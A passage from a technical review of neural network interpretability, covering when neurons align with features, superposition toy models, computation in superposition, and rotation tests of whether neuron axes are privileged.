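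Sparsity does not seem to explain these results, although a ReLU also sets many activations to zero. When the researchers instead penalised the sum of the absolute activations, at several strengths, the neurons stayed mixed. For two uniform features without biases, this penalty slightly favours mixing because the absolute activations add up to 1 on average in the aligned code but to only 0.94 after a 45-degree rotation.

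But these features were dense, meaning that all of them were usually active. The result reverses for categories, only one of which is present at a time. An aligned code for two categories produces (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the absolute activations add up to 1. Rotating the code by 45 degrees raises that sum to 1.41. When Whittington and colleagues trained an autoencoder on six categories, a sparsity penalty alone gave different categories different neurons. The effect of a sparsity penalty therefore depends on which combinations of features occur in the data.

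### Range instead of independence

The same is true of the energy penalty. The first theorem used independence mainly to show that all the features can reach their worst values at once. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) gives the exact condition for any finite dataset, whether or not its features are independent.

They consider a linear autoencoder with more neurons than features. It must keep its activations non-negative, recover the features exactly and minimise its energy plus a penalty on its squared weights. Subtract each feature's average, and if necessary flip its sign so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. In the cheapest autoencoder, each neuron then responds to at most one feature if and only if

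(min w·x)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼ wₖ ⟨xⱼ xₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min xⱼ)²

for every list of weights w that mixes at least two features. The minima are taken over the dataset, and ⟨xⱼ xₖ⟩ is the average product of two features.

The first term is the squared bias of a neuron that mixes the features with weights w. The right-hand side is the sum of the squared biases of separate neurons with the same weights. The middle term accounts for correlation. If the features tend to have opposite signs, a neuron that adds two of them varies less and so incurs a smaller penalty. If the inequality fails for any w, the autoencoder with the lowest total penalty contains a mixed neuron. The inequality does not depend on the strength of the weight penalty, because separate neurons already minimise the weights for a code of a given size.

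Two datasets of four equally likely points show the difference:

| | Points (±1, ±1) | Points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 2 | 1 |
| Aligned: bias of each neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Aligned: energy | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees: bias of each neuron | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees: energy | 2 + 4 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The features are uncorrelated in both datasets. In the first, both features sometimes equal −1 together, so a neuron that adds them needs a large bias. In the second, one feature is always zero when the other is at an extreme, so a neuron that adds them with weights of 0.71 never falls below −0.71, and mixing saves energy. With these weights, the inequality is 2 > 1 for the first dataset, which holds, and 0.5 > 1 for the second, which fails.

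Aligned neurons can use less energy even when the features depend on each other. Suppose (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each occur 40% of the time, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) each occur 10% of the time. The features then have a correlation of 0.6. But all four corners still occur, so the biases are the same as before, and the energy is again 4 for the aligned code and 6 for the rotated one.

The condition also has a geometric form. Let F be a matrix with (min xⱼ)² on its diagonal and −⟨xⱼ xₖ⟩ everywhere else. The points y that satisfy

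yᵀF⁻¹y = 1

usually form an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. The neurons align exactly when this ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the data, which for two features is the shape that a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points. In both datasets in the table, F is the identity matrix and the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The circle fits inside the square formed by the first dataset but not inside the diamond formed by the second, whose sides are only 0.71 from the centre. In the correlated example the circle becomes an ellipse that extends 1.26 units towards the two rarer corners, which are 1.41 units away, so it still fits. If F has a negative eigenvalue, the curve extends to infinity, no dataset can enclose it, and the cheapest code is mixed.

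The neurons therefore align if every pair of features can reach all combinations of its extreme values. Dorrell and colleagues extended this simpler rule to multidimensional features, such as angles, and to energy measures that raise activations to any power above 1. If the energy is just the sum of the activations, a mixed code may use the same energy as an aligned one.

Because the condition depends on extreme points, a single rare input can determine whether the neurons align, but only if the network must recover every input exactly. One test used the four corners of a square and gave one of them a probability of only 1%. The neurons aligned when the penalty on reconstruction errors was heavy, but with a lighter penalty the network reconstructed the rare corner inaccurately and mixed the features. In practice, a corner affects alignment only if it occurs often enough for errors there to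 matter.

The condition also assumes that the network receives the features separately. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington extended it to inputs that are any linear mixture of the features. If two features have similar directions in the input, the weight penalty favours giving them similar directions in the layer too. This can produce mixed neurons where the range of the features alone would favour separate ones, or the reverse.

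### Cutting corners off the data

Dorrell and colleagues tested the idea in nonlinear networks by removing combinations of features from the training data. In the simplest task, each image had 81 pixels, one of which was on. A network with 25 hidden ReLU neurons, trained with penalties on its activations and weights, had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). When all 81 combinations occurred equally often, separate neurons encoded "what" and "where".

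They then changed the data in several ways:

- Removing a single combination from one corner of the 9-by-9 table of combinations was not enough to mix the neurons, but removing more from the same corner was.
- Removing combinations along the diagonals, from the centre outwards, left the neurons separate, even when one combination was missing from each corner.
- Repeating some combinations to make "what" and "where" correlated caused less mixing than cutting a corner, even when the statistical dependence was equally strong.

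An autoencoder with three features showed the same pattern, as did an image model that restricts each latent neuron to ten values. The exact inequality does not apply to these networks, so the experiments support only the general trend. The strength of the dependence between two features was a poor predictor of whether neurons would mix them. It mattered more whether the features' extreme values occurred together.

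The trend also holds for features that change over time. A recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself at each step, can learn to produce two waves, cos(t) and cos(2t). These waves never reach −1 together, because the second is at 1 whenever the first is at −1. Dorrell and colleagues found that neurons mix two waves when one frequency is a whole multiple of the other. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the neurons keep them separate.

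### Grid cells and rewards

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire when an animal is at any of several places arranged in a hexagonal pattern. Two experiments published in 2019 had different results on how rewards affect these cells. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the pattern, but the cells still encoded only position. Boccara and colleagues found that the pattern shifted towards the rewards, so the cells encoded a mixture of position and reward.

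The range condition explains the difference better than independence, the explanation Whittington and colleagues gave. Boccara's team kept the possible reward sites fixed for a whole day, which made some combinations of position and reward impossible. Butler's team alternated between rewards in particular places and rewards scattered at random, so every combination could occur. Dorrell and colleagues point out that position and reward were not independent in either experiment, because even Butler's animals were much more likely to find rewards in some places than in others.

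To test this account, Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to report their own position and their displacement from a reward. The reward was in one of two fixed places in some simulated rooms and in a random place in the others. As the share of fixed-reward rooms rose, the neurons kept encoding position and reward separately, and mixed them only when every room was of this kind. The simulation reproduces both findings, but the researchers devised the explanation after seeing them. Recording grid cells while varying which combinations the animal encounters would be a stronger test.

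A related simulation suggests that researchers may sometimes report mixed neurons where there are none. A network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination, and each neuron encoded a single object. When the researchers analysed the neurons as if they knew of only two objects, the neurons for the third appeared to respond to a mixture of those two. Dorrell and colleagues do not think this explains all mixed selectivity in the brain. Some entorhinal cells appear to combine position and velocity because the brain needs both to update its estimate of the animal's position.

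### Specialised neurons without an energy penalty

Neurons can also specialise without any penalty on their activity. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks on clustered data, with a different rule for the output in each cluster. The main experiment used 25 clusters and 60 input coordinates. The first 25 coordinates indicated the cluster, with an average of 1 in the matching coordinate and 0 in the others. Each of the next 25 determined the output for one cluster, through a polynomial, a sine or a similar curve. The last ten were irrelevant. The networks had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and were trained on 500,000 examples without cluster labels.

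The researchers scored each neuron in two ways. The specialisation score measures how much of the neuron's weight vector lies in the plane spanned by one cluster's two relevant coordinates. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 on those coordinates, and other weights with a combined length of 2, scores 5/√29, or 0.93. They counted a neuron as specialised if it scored at least 0.9. The monosemanticity score is the share of the neuron's total squared activation that comes from its own cluster, assuming all clusters are equally common. A neuron that responded equally to all 25 clusters would score 0.04.

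Both scores depend on the nonlinearity. ReGLU is SwiGLU with a ReLU instead of SiLU. In the table, a neuron is active if it belongs to the smallest group that accounts for 99.9% of the layer's total weight on the output.

| Nonlinearity | Active neurons | Specialised, as a share of active neurons | Average monosemanticity score of specialised neurons | Specialised neurons with a score above 0.5 |
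|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 0.65 | 66% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 0.44 | 46% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 0.95 | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 0.67 | 72% |

Chance cannot explain the specialisation, because essentially no neurons reached 0.9 when the researchers gave the weights random directions. But specialised neurons were often not monosemantic. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of active neurons that were both specialised and mainly active on their own cluster. This share was about 10% with ReLU, about 36% with GELU, and just over 40% with ReGLU and SwiGLU.

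A neuron can have the right weights and still respond to the wrong inputs, because the coordinate that determines one cluster's output also varies in every other cluster. For example, a ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 on both of its cluster's coordinates and no bias scores 1 for specialisation, but it is also active on about half of the inputs from other clusters. Raising the weight on the cluster coordinate to 5 and setting the bias to −4 would keep the specialisation score at 1 and make the neuron almost inactive outside its cluster.

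The main experiment placed every relevant direction along an input coordinate, which might have made specialisation easier. Abedsoltan and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 50 clusters, whose directions were not on the input axes and not all at right angles to each other. The share of specialised neurons ranged from 22% with ReLU to 75% with ReGLU. With both ReLU and ReGLU, more than 99% of the specialised neurons were mainly active on their own cluster, compared with 65% for GELU and 69% for SwiGLU. The ReLU and SwiGLU networks in this experiment also had no penalty on their weights, so their specialisation did not come from an explicit energy penalty.

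The researchers also proved that specialisation can begin early in training. Their theorem covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unlimited data, very small starting weights and the same cubic rule in every cluster. For almost every random start, each neuron turns towards the plane of a single cluster, and every cluster is equally likely. With 25 clusters, 196 neurons are enough to cover all of them with a probability of at least 99%. The theorem does not establish how long the specialisation lasts, and most of the active neurons in the trained ReLU network fell short of the 0.9 threshold. *Compressive Sensing*, a 2026 survey chapter on related mathematics, describes this early phase as understood for networks with one hidden layer, but the later dynamics as hard to predict and the extension to deeper networks as wide open.

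Specialised neurons may help a network learn from less data. Abedsoltan and colleagues compared their networks with the Recursive Feature Machine, a method that learns which input directions matter but uses the same directions for every input. The two performed about equally well with one or two clusters, but the networks did better with more clusters. When every cluster depends on a different direction, all the directions matter about equally on average, so choosing one set of directions for every input helps little.

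A second theorem makes this precise as the number of clusters K grows. A suitable network's error goes to zero with a number of examples proportional to K⁷, but the Recursive Feature Machine's error does not go to zero with any fixed power of K, even if the method is given the true average importance of each direction. The theorem concerns the network that best fits the data within a limit on its weights, and gradient descent may not find that network. The proof uses specialised neurons to show that a good network exists, but does not show that the best-fitting one must contain them. The bound is also far from practical, since K⁷ is about 6 billion for 25 clusters, while the experiments needed only 500,000 examples.

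In these experiments, the researchers also knew every relevant direction in advance, and the networks had 4,096 neurons for only 25 or 50 clusters. A language model may lack these advantages.

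## What happens when there are more features than neurons?

A language model probably has many more useful features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues built a small model of that situation in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and most current explanations of polysemantic neurons start from that model.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so they made up their own. Each input is a list x of n numbers, and each number is the strength of one feature. A feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. When active, it takes a random value between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

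h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the feature's importance, or how much an error on that feature counts. For comparison, the researchers also trained a linear model, which has no ReLU.

The first models compressed 20 features into 5 coordinates, and each feature was 70% as important as the one before it. The linear model represented the five most important features and ignored the other 15, however sparse the features were. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five, and the less important ones were the first to share dimensions. They initially formed pairs with opposite directions, and other arrangements appeared at higher sparsity. A model with 80 features and 20 coordinates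 behaved similarly. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results.

The layer h has no nonlinearity, so rotating W changes neither the outputs nor the loss. Even when five features fit into five coordinates, the loss does not favor aligning the features with those coordinates. The experiment therefore demonstrates superposition, but it cannot show when features line up with neurons.

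### Benefit and interference

The linear model's loss contains two opposing terms. If the features are independent and equally variable, and the bias accounts for their averages, the expected loss is proportional to

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum is large when the model leaves features out and zero when every direction has length 1. Elhage and colleagues call reducing this sum the feature benefit. The second sum is the penalty for interference, which is positive whenever two directions are not at right angles.

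A linear model gains nothing by making two equally important features share a single coordinate. Dropping the second feature, with W = (1, 0), gives a total error of 1. Storing both as an opposite pair, with W = (1, −1), gives 2. The best opposite pair, W = (0.71, −0.71), also gives 1. Making the features sparser multiplies all these errors by the same factor, so sharing still doesn't help.

With a ReLU on the output, W = (1, −1) is the earlier one-neuron code h = x₁ − x₂, which fails only when both features are active. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected squared error for features that are on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). Dropping one feature gives an error of p, because its readout is wrong by 1 whenever it is on. Sharing the neuron gives an error of 2p², because both readouts are wrong by 1 whenever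 both features are on. The two errors are equal at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.01 for dropping and 0.0002 for sharing. A network could also guess the dropped feature's average instead of zero, which lowers the error from dropping to p(1 − p). Sharing then gives a smaller error only if p is below one third.

As features become sparser, the harm from interference shrinks faster than the benefit of representing a feature, because the harm is proportional to p² and the benefit to p, where p is the probability that a feature is active.

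Some arrangements also produce errors when only one feature is active. Suppose five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon in two dimensions. A feature with strength 1 adds 0.31 to the readouts of its two neighbours and −0.81 to those of the other two features. The ReLU removes the negative values. A negative bias can remove the 0.31, but it also lowers the readout of the active feature. The trained networks had a slight negative bias and compensated for it with longer feature directions.

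Small changes in the data can cause an abrupt change in the solution. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two features and only one coordinate to store them in, varying p and the importance of the second feature. Depending on these values, the second feature was missing, shared the coordinate with the first, or was the only one stored, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. Tom McGrath calculated the loss exactly for a version without a bias and found that the best weights can also be about (0.71, 0.71) when both features are important and often active. The network then outputs the average of the two features for each of them.

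### Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer

To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the hidden layer too:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The hidden layer now has special axes, and each entry of W connects one feature to one neuron. The experiment used ten features and five neurons, and made each feature 75% as important as the one before. Such small networks were hard to train, so the researchers trained 1,000 at each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss.

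In this model, the neurons were monosemantic when the features were dense. As the features became sparser, sharing neurons became beneficial, and some neurons represented a second feature while others remained monosemantic. At higher sparsity, the neurons mixed more features, but a feature still typically corresponded to a particular set of neurons.

The researchers acknowledge a serious weakness in the model. Its task is to reproduce the input, and the hidden ReLU only makes this harder. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them all positive, so the ReLU has no effect. Without biases, a network with enough features can average over many of them to imitate a bias.

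They therefore chose a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each feature. Active features now range from −1 to 1, and the two layers have separate weights. A network can compute each absolute value with two neurons, because

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

With three features and six neurons, the trained network gave each feature its own pair of neurons. Other networks had 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough to give 20 features their own pairs. Each neuron again represented one feature when the features were dense. When they were sparse, the neurons mixed several features, but the network still computed useful approximations of the absolute values.

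At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic, while some others were highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from its main feature, and its weaker activations come from a mixture. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate it most would therefore think it was monosemantic. Researchers have reported the same pattern in language models.

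One network also contained neurons that spread interference unevenly between two features. An ordinary shared neuron might compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and add its activation equally to both outputs. If only x₁ is active, at 1, the second output wrongly receives 1. If only x₂ is active, at −1, the first output wrongly receives 1. Suppose the neuron instead computes ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), then adds 0.5 times its activation to the first output and 2 times to the second. Each output still receives the correct value of 1 from its own feature, but x₁ now wrongly adds 4 to the second output, while x₂ wrongly adds only 0.25 to the first. In the trained network, another neuron strongly lowered the second output whenever the first feature would have raised it, and the output's ReLU turned the negative result into zero.

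### Dividing a limited capacity

The experiments leave open how a network should divide its dimensions among features of different importance. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. It is 1 for a direction at right angles to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair and 2/5 for each corner of the pentagon. A feature that the network doesn't represent has a capacity of 0. The capacities in a layer add up to at most m, the number of dimensions, so the features have to share a limited total.

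When capacity is divided to minimize the loss, a little more of it would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature whose capacity is between 0 and 1. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would help. A feature has a capacity of 1 if a little more would reduce the loss by more than this amount even at a full dimension, and 0 if even the first small addition would reduce it by less. Features share dimensions only when capacity has diminishing returns. If each addition reduces the loss by more than the last, the best division gives each feature either a full dimension or none.

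Scherlis and colleagues solved a case in which the target is a weighted sum of squared features, Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², and the network can use only the sum of m squared neurons plus a bias. If the features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, the expected loss at the best bias is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (|Wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where k is the kurtosis of the features. Sparse features have a high kurtosis, which increases the cost of representing a feature badly but not the cost of interference.

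If k is above 3, the solution depends on an importance threshold t, which is set by the budget. Features with importance vᵢ above t get a full dimension each, those below 2t/(k − 1) get none, and those in between share dimensions. For features that are uniformly distributed around zero when active, k is 1.8/p. If p = 0.1, then k = 18, and features share dimensions if their importance is between about 12% and 100% of t. If p is 0.6 or more, k is at most 3, so no features share dimensions and the network represents only the m most important ones.

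We can't infer from capacity which neurons mix which features. The network in this example outputs |Wx|² plus a bias. Rotating Wx doesn't change its length, so the output doesn't depend on which axes the neurons use, even though each neuron squares its input. But the arrangement of the features limits how much a good choice of axes could reduce the mixing. In Elhage and colleagues' first model, features often formed small groups at right angles to one another. If each group is a pair of features pointing in opposite directions, some rotation leaves each neuron with only two features. In the squared model, all the features that share space form one large group, so the neurons mix many features under any rotation.

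### Mixing by chance

A neuron can also represent several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to the random weights a network starts with.

Their main model is again an autoencoder with a ReLU on its output, but it has at least as many hidden neurons as features. Every training input contains exactly one active feature, and a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute activations encourages each feature to use few neurons. Leaving interference aside, and apart from a constant factor, the weight w between a feature and a neuron grows at the rate

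(1 − |Wᵢ|²) w − λ

if w is positive, and a negative weight behaves the same way with the signs reversed. The first term is larger for large weights, but the penalty pulls on every weight equally. Weights larger than λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²) grow and smaller ones shrink. With λ = 0.01 and |Wᵢ|² = 0.9, for example, the threshold is 0.1. As the feature's direction approaches length 1, the threshold rises, until only one neuron still represents the feature. This is usually the neuron that had the largest weight at the start.

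Two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the weaker one loses its place on that neuron. If the signs are opposite, as they are half the time, the output ReLU prevents any error when only one feature is active, so both features stay. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

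n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

With 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons when there are 256 neurons, and still about 4 when there are 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed with the formula. Avoiding such collisions by adding neurons would take a number of neurons comparable to the square of the number of features.

When the researchers posted these results on a forum, one reader objected that the results probably depended on two features never being active at once. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together and training lasted long enough. The researchers agreed that the assumption mattered and that someone should test it, but they considered it fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They expected the competition between neurons to dominate in most cases.

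The objection is strongest early in training, before the features have settled. Once two features share a neuron with opposite signs, moving one of them a small distance δ towards an empty neuron raises the penalty by about λδ but reduces the error on inputs that contain both features only in proportion to δ². Gradient descent could therefore leave them sharing the neuron even if separating them completely would lower the loss.

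The reader also asked why the penalty was necessary, since without it opposite features would share a neuron harmlessly. The researchers replied that without the penalty the hidden layer could be rotated freely, so it would make little sense to ask what a single neuron represents. The published version also lists noise in the neurons as a possible cause of incidental mixing.

### Computing more functions than there are neurons

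Most of these models only store features and read them back, but a layer in a real network also has to compute new ones. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features. The absolute-value network was an early example of this.

Computing features requires many more neurons than storing them. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit about networks that compute d features, each active when a particular pair of inputs is active. If only a few features are active at once, a layer can store d of them in a number of dimensions proportional to log d. But a network design of fixed depth and precision that can compute the features for any list of d pairs needs about √d neurons, apart from logarithmic factors. A network specialised for one list may need fewer.

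Kaarel Hänni and colleagues found a way to compute all pairs at once, which the survey also describes. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so a neuron connected to inputs 3, 8 and 20 is active only when at least two of them are on. To check whether inputs 3 and 8 are both on, the readout averages all the neurons connected to both. Some of these neurons may also respond to other pairs, but averaging keeps the error small if few inputs are on. Every neuron is polysemantic by design. The number of neurons grows as the eighth power of log d, where d is now the number of inputs. For a million inputs that is about 25 billion neurons, before any constant factors, so the guarantee has little bearing on networks of practical size.

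It is less clear that training finds such solutions. Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs, and it did better than a network that computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. But Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the training target was accidentally ReLU(x) + Mx instead of ReLU(x), where M mixes the inputs. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the mixing also lost its advantage when they fine-tuned it without the mixing.

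In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and changed the power used in the loss. With the usual squared error, the network still computed only half of the 100 functions. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Higher powers penalise large errors more heavily relative to small ones. For example, one error of 1 and four errors of 0.5 have the same total when squared, but the fourth powers add up to 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

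In the network trained on fourth powers, each input activated a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. To check that these sets identify the inputs, the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons. The network's largest output then matched the second input for every pair they tested. A network that dropped half the functions had about 28 times the loss of this one. But the shared code was not exact, because the network's outputs were consistently too small, which limited the interference.

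So sparse inputs and a shortage of neurons are not always enough to make features share neurons, and the choice of loss can decide whether they do. Sharing can also look different from what the theory describes. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy network trained to compute all pairs learned dense circuits rather than the sparse connections used in theoretical constructions. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) adds that counting dimensions cannot identify computation in superposition, because several mechanisms are consistent with a layer much narrower than the number of features. A low average error can also be misleading, because a layer that computes enough functions can get a fraction below 10⁻²¹ of them wrong on average and still get at least one wrong on most inputs.

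### Interference weights

Superposition also complicates the connections between features. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) return to the original model and treat WᵀW as a table of weights from each input feature to each output feature. The task is to copy every feature, so the useful weights are those from a feature to itself. In the pentagon, each feature also has weights of 0.31 and −0.81 to the others. These interference weights affect the output but don't help with the task. Someone who had identified every feature correctly would still find them when tracing how one feature influences another.

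The researchers trained a model with 100 features and 20 dimensions twice, from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Earlier work by Anthropic found a similar pattern in a small language model's weights from features to output tokens, which suggests that interference weights also occur in real models.

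In the copying task, the useful weights are mostly larger than the others, so a size cut-off could separate them. When Olah and colleagues replaced copying with a more complicated circuit, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful weights and the others overlapped in size. Another method is to remove each weight in turn and see whether the loss rises, but ten million features would have 10¹⁴ weights between them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a method that takes less computation and learns to rank the weights. On a toy model with 128 features, keeping only the highest-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping them all, as expected if the rest were mostly interference. Olah and colleagues stress that they have low confidence in their findings, and neither study shows that useful weights can be separated this way in a large model.

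### How far the toy results apply to large models

Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to show superposition and a mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, but they were much less sure that the geometric arrangements would carry over. Their main experiments used independent features, whereas the features of real text often occur together. When features occur together, as "Christmas" and "December" do, interference between them can help the readout. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, autoencoders with a narrow hidden layer or a penalty on their weights learned arrangements in which interference was helpful and features with related meanings formed clusters.

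The evidence from larger models is mostly indirect. Yizhou Liu and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, predicted from a toy model that strong superposition makes the loss fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width of the layer. In publicly available language models, they found that the loss fell roughly as 1/m^0.91. But they treated each token as a feature and looked for superposition only in the final matrix, which scores the next token, so the result does not show that interference causes the same trend in earlier layers.

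Elhage and colleagues also predicted that mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons for each token, should have less superposition. If inactive neurons require no computation, a network could replace one shared neuron with several dedicated ones and need little extra computation. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from a shortage of neurons, an unlucky initialization, or features that lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Measuring this would require knowing the model's features and their directions, which researchers could read from W in the toy models.

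## How can one test whether neurons carry more meaning than random directions?

Nobody has a complete list of a trained model's features, but researchers can still test whether its neurons carry more meaning than random directions. They choose a target, such as a set of labelled concepts, recordings from a brain or the neurons of another network, and measure how well single neurons match it. Then they rotate the activation vectors at random and measure how well the new axes match the same target. If the match is just as good, the neurons are no more informative about the target than random directions are. If it is worse, the original axes are special, at least with respect to that target.

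Suppose two networks have two neurons each and represent the same two features, which are uncorrelated and equally variable. If both networks give each feature its own neuron, each neuron in one network correlates perfectly with a neuron in the other. If we then rotate the first network's activations by 45 degrees, each of its axes becomes an equal mixture of the two features, and its best correlation with a neuron in the second network falls from 1 to 0.71. But if the first network's features had already been at a random angle to its neurons, another random rotation would not change the best correlation on average.

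Researchers can also rotate the axes gradually. A rotation in many dimensions consists of turns in separate planes, so researchers can perform part of it by turning each plane through a fraction α of its full angle. The axes are the original neurons at α = 0 and fully random at α = 1.

### Why distances cannot reveal the axes

The rotation test needs a measure that matches one axis at a time, because some other similarity measures can miss a rotation. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distances between inputs in one network with those in the other. Rotations preserve distances, so the RSA score in the two-neuron example is 1 both before and after the rotation. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products, which rotations also preserve. Linear regression predicts one network's neurons from weighted sums of the other's. It cannot detect a rotation of the network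 it predicts from, because new weights can undo the rotation.

### Early tests on image classifiers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared neurons in the upper layers of networks with random directions, which are random weighted sums of those neurons' activations. For each neuron and each random direction, they looked at the images that gave the highest values. The images in each set seemed to share visible properties, and the researchers found no distinction between neurons and random directions. They suggested that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

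In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took as their default hypothesis that neurons carry no more meaning than random directions. To test it, they counted the concepts that individual neurons detected. They used images in which people had marked the regions showing particular concepts. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the regions where it was strongly active overlapped enough with the marked ones. They then applied a random rotation to the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognise places, and counted again. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

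A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation ten times and found fewer matches with nameable concepts in networks trained on places and on ordinary objects. To test whether the rotation harmed classification, the researchers froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones on either the original or the rotated activations. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with the rotated ones, as expected, because the rotation came after the layer's ReLU, where the next layer's weights can absorb it. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even if one has far more neurons that match nameable concepts.

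The 80% drop is compatible with the finding that random directions look meaningful, because the two teams measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues judged whether the images with the highest values had something in common. A random direction can easily pass this test, since images that lie far out in the same direction are probably similar in other ways too. Bau and colleagues required a match with a concept on a fixed list. The rotated axes still matched a fifth as many concepts as the neurons did, so someone who inspected a few random directions could well find meaningful ones.

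The count includes each concept only once, so it would fall if many rotated axes detected "sky", even if each axis was easy to interpret. But Godfrey and colleagues counted every unit that matched a concept in ResNet-50, and that number also fell under rotation, which suggests that rotation reduces more than the variety of concepts.

### Special axes that differ between networks

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) rotated the values before the ReLU instead of after it. They started with a small image classifier that was 92% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They rotated the first layer's weighted sums, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then repeated this for each later layer in turn. Accuracy fell sharply, and more so in deeper layers. The error rose about as much as with random,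 untrained weights in the frozen layers. Retraining could not undo a rotation once a ReLU had acted on the rotated values.

The axes therefore matter within a network, but different networks do not necessarily find the same ones. Brown and colleagues also trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts and reordered the neurons of one to match the other as closely as possible. The average correlation between matched neurons stayed far below 1 and hardly changed in networks up to 32 times wider. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched each other less well than two untrained ones.

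Earlier researchers found that they could reorder the neurons of two wide networks, average the networks' weights, and lose little accuracy, which suggested a closer match between the networks' neurons. Brown and colleagues found that averaging also became less harmful with width when they did not reorder the neurons, and when they averaged a trained network with a random one. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise better, which would explain the earlier result without any closer match between neurons.

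Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first two blocks into another, froze them and trained the later blocks from a new random start. The later layers of the two networks then matched considerably better than they did without shared early layers, both in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer. The axes of a later layer therefore depend partly on those of the layers before it.

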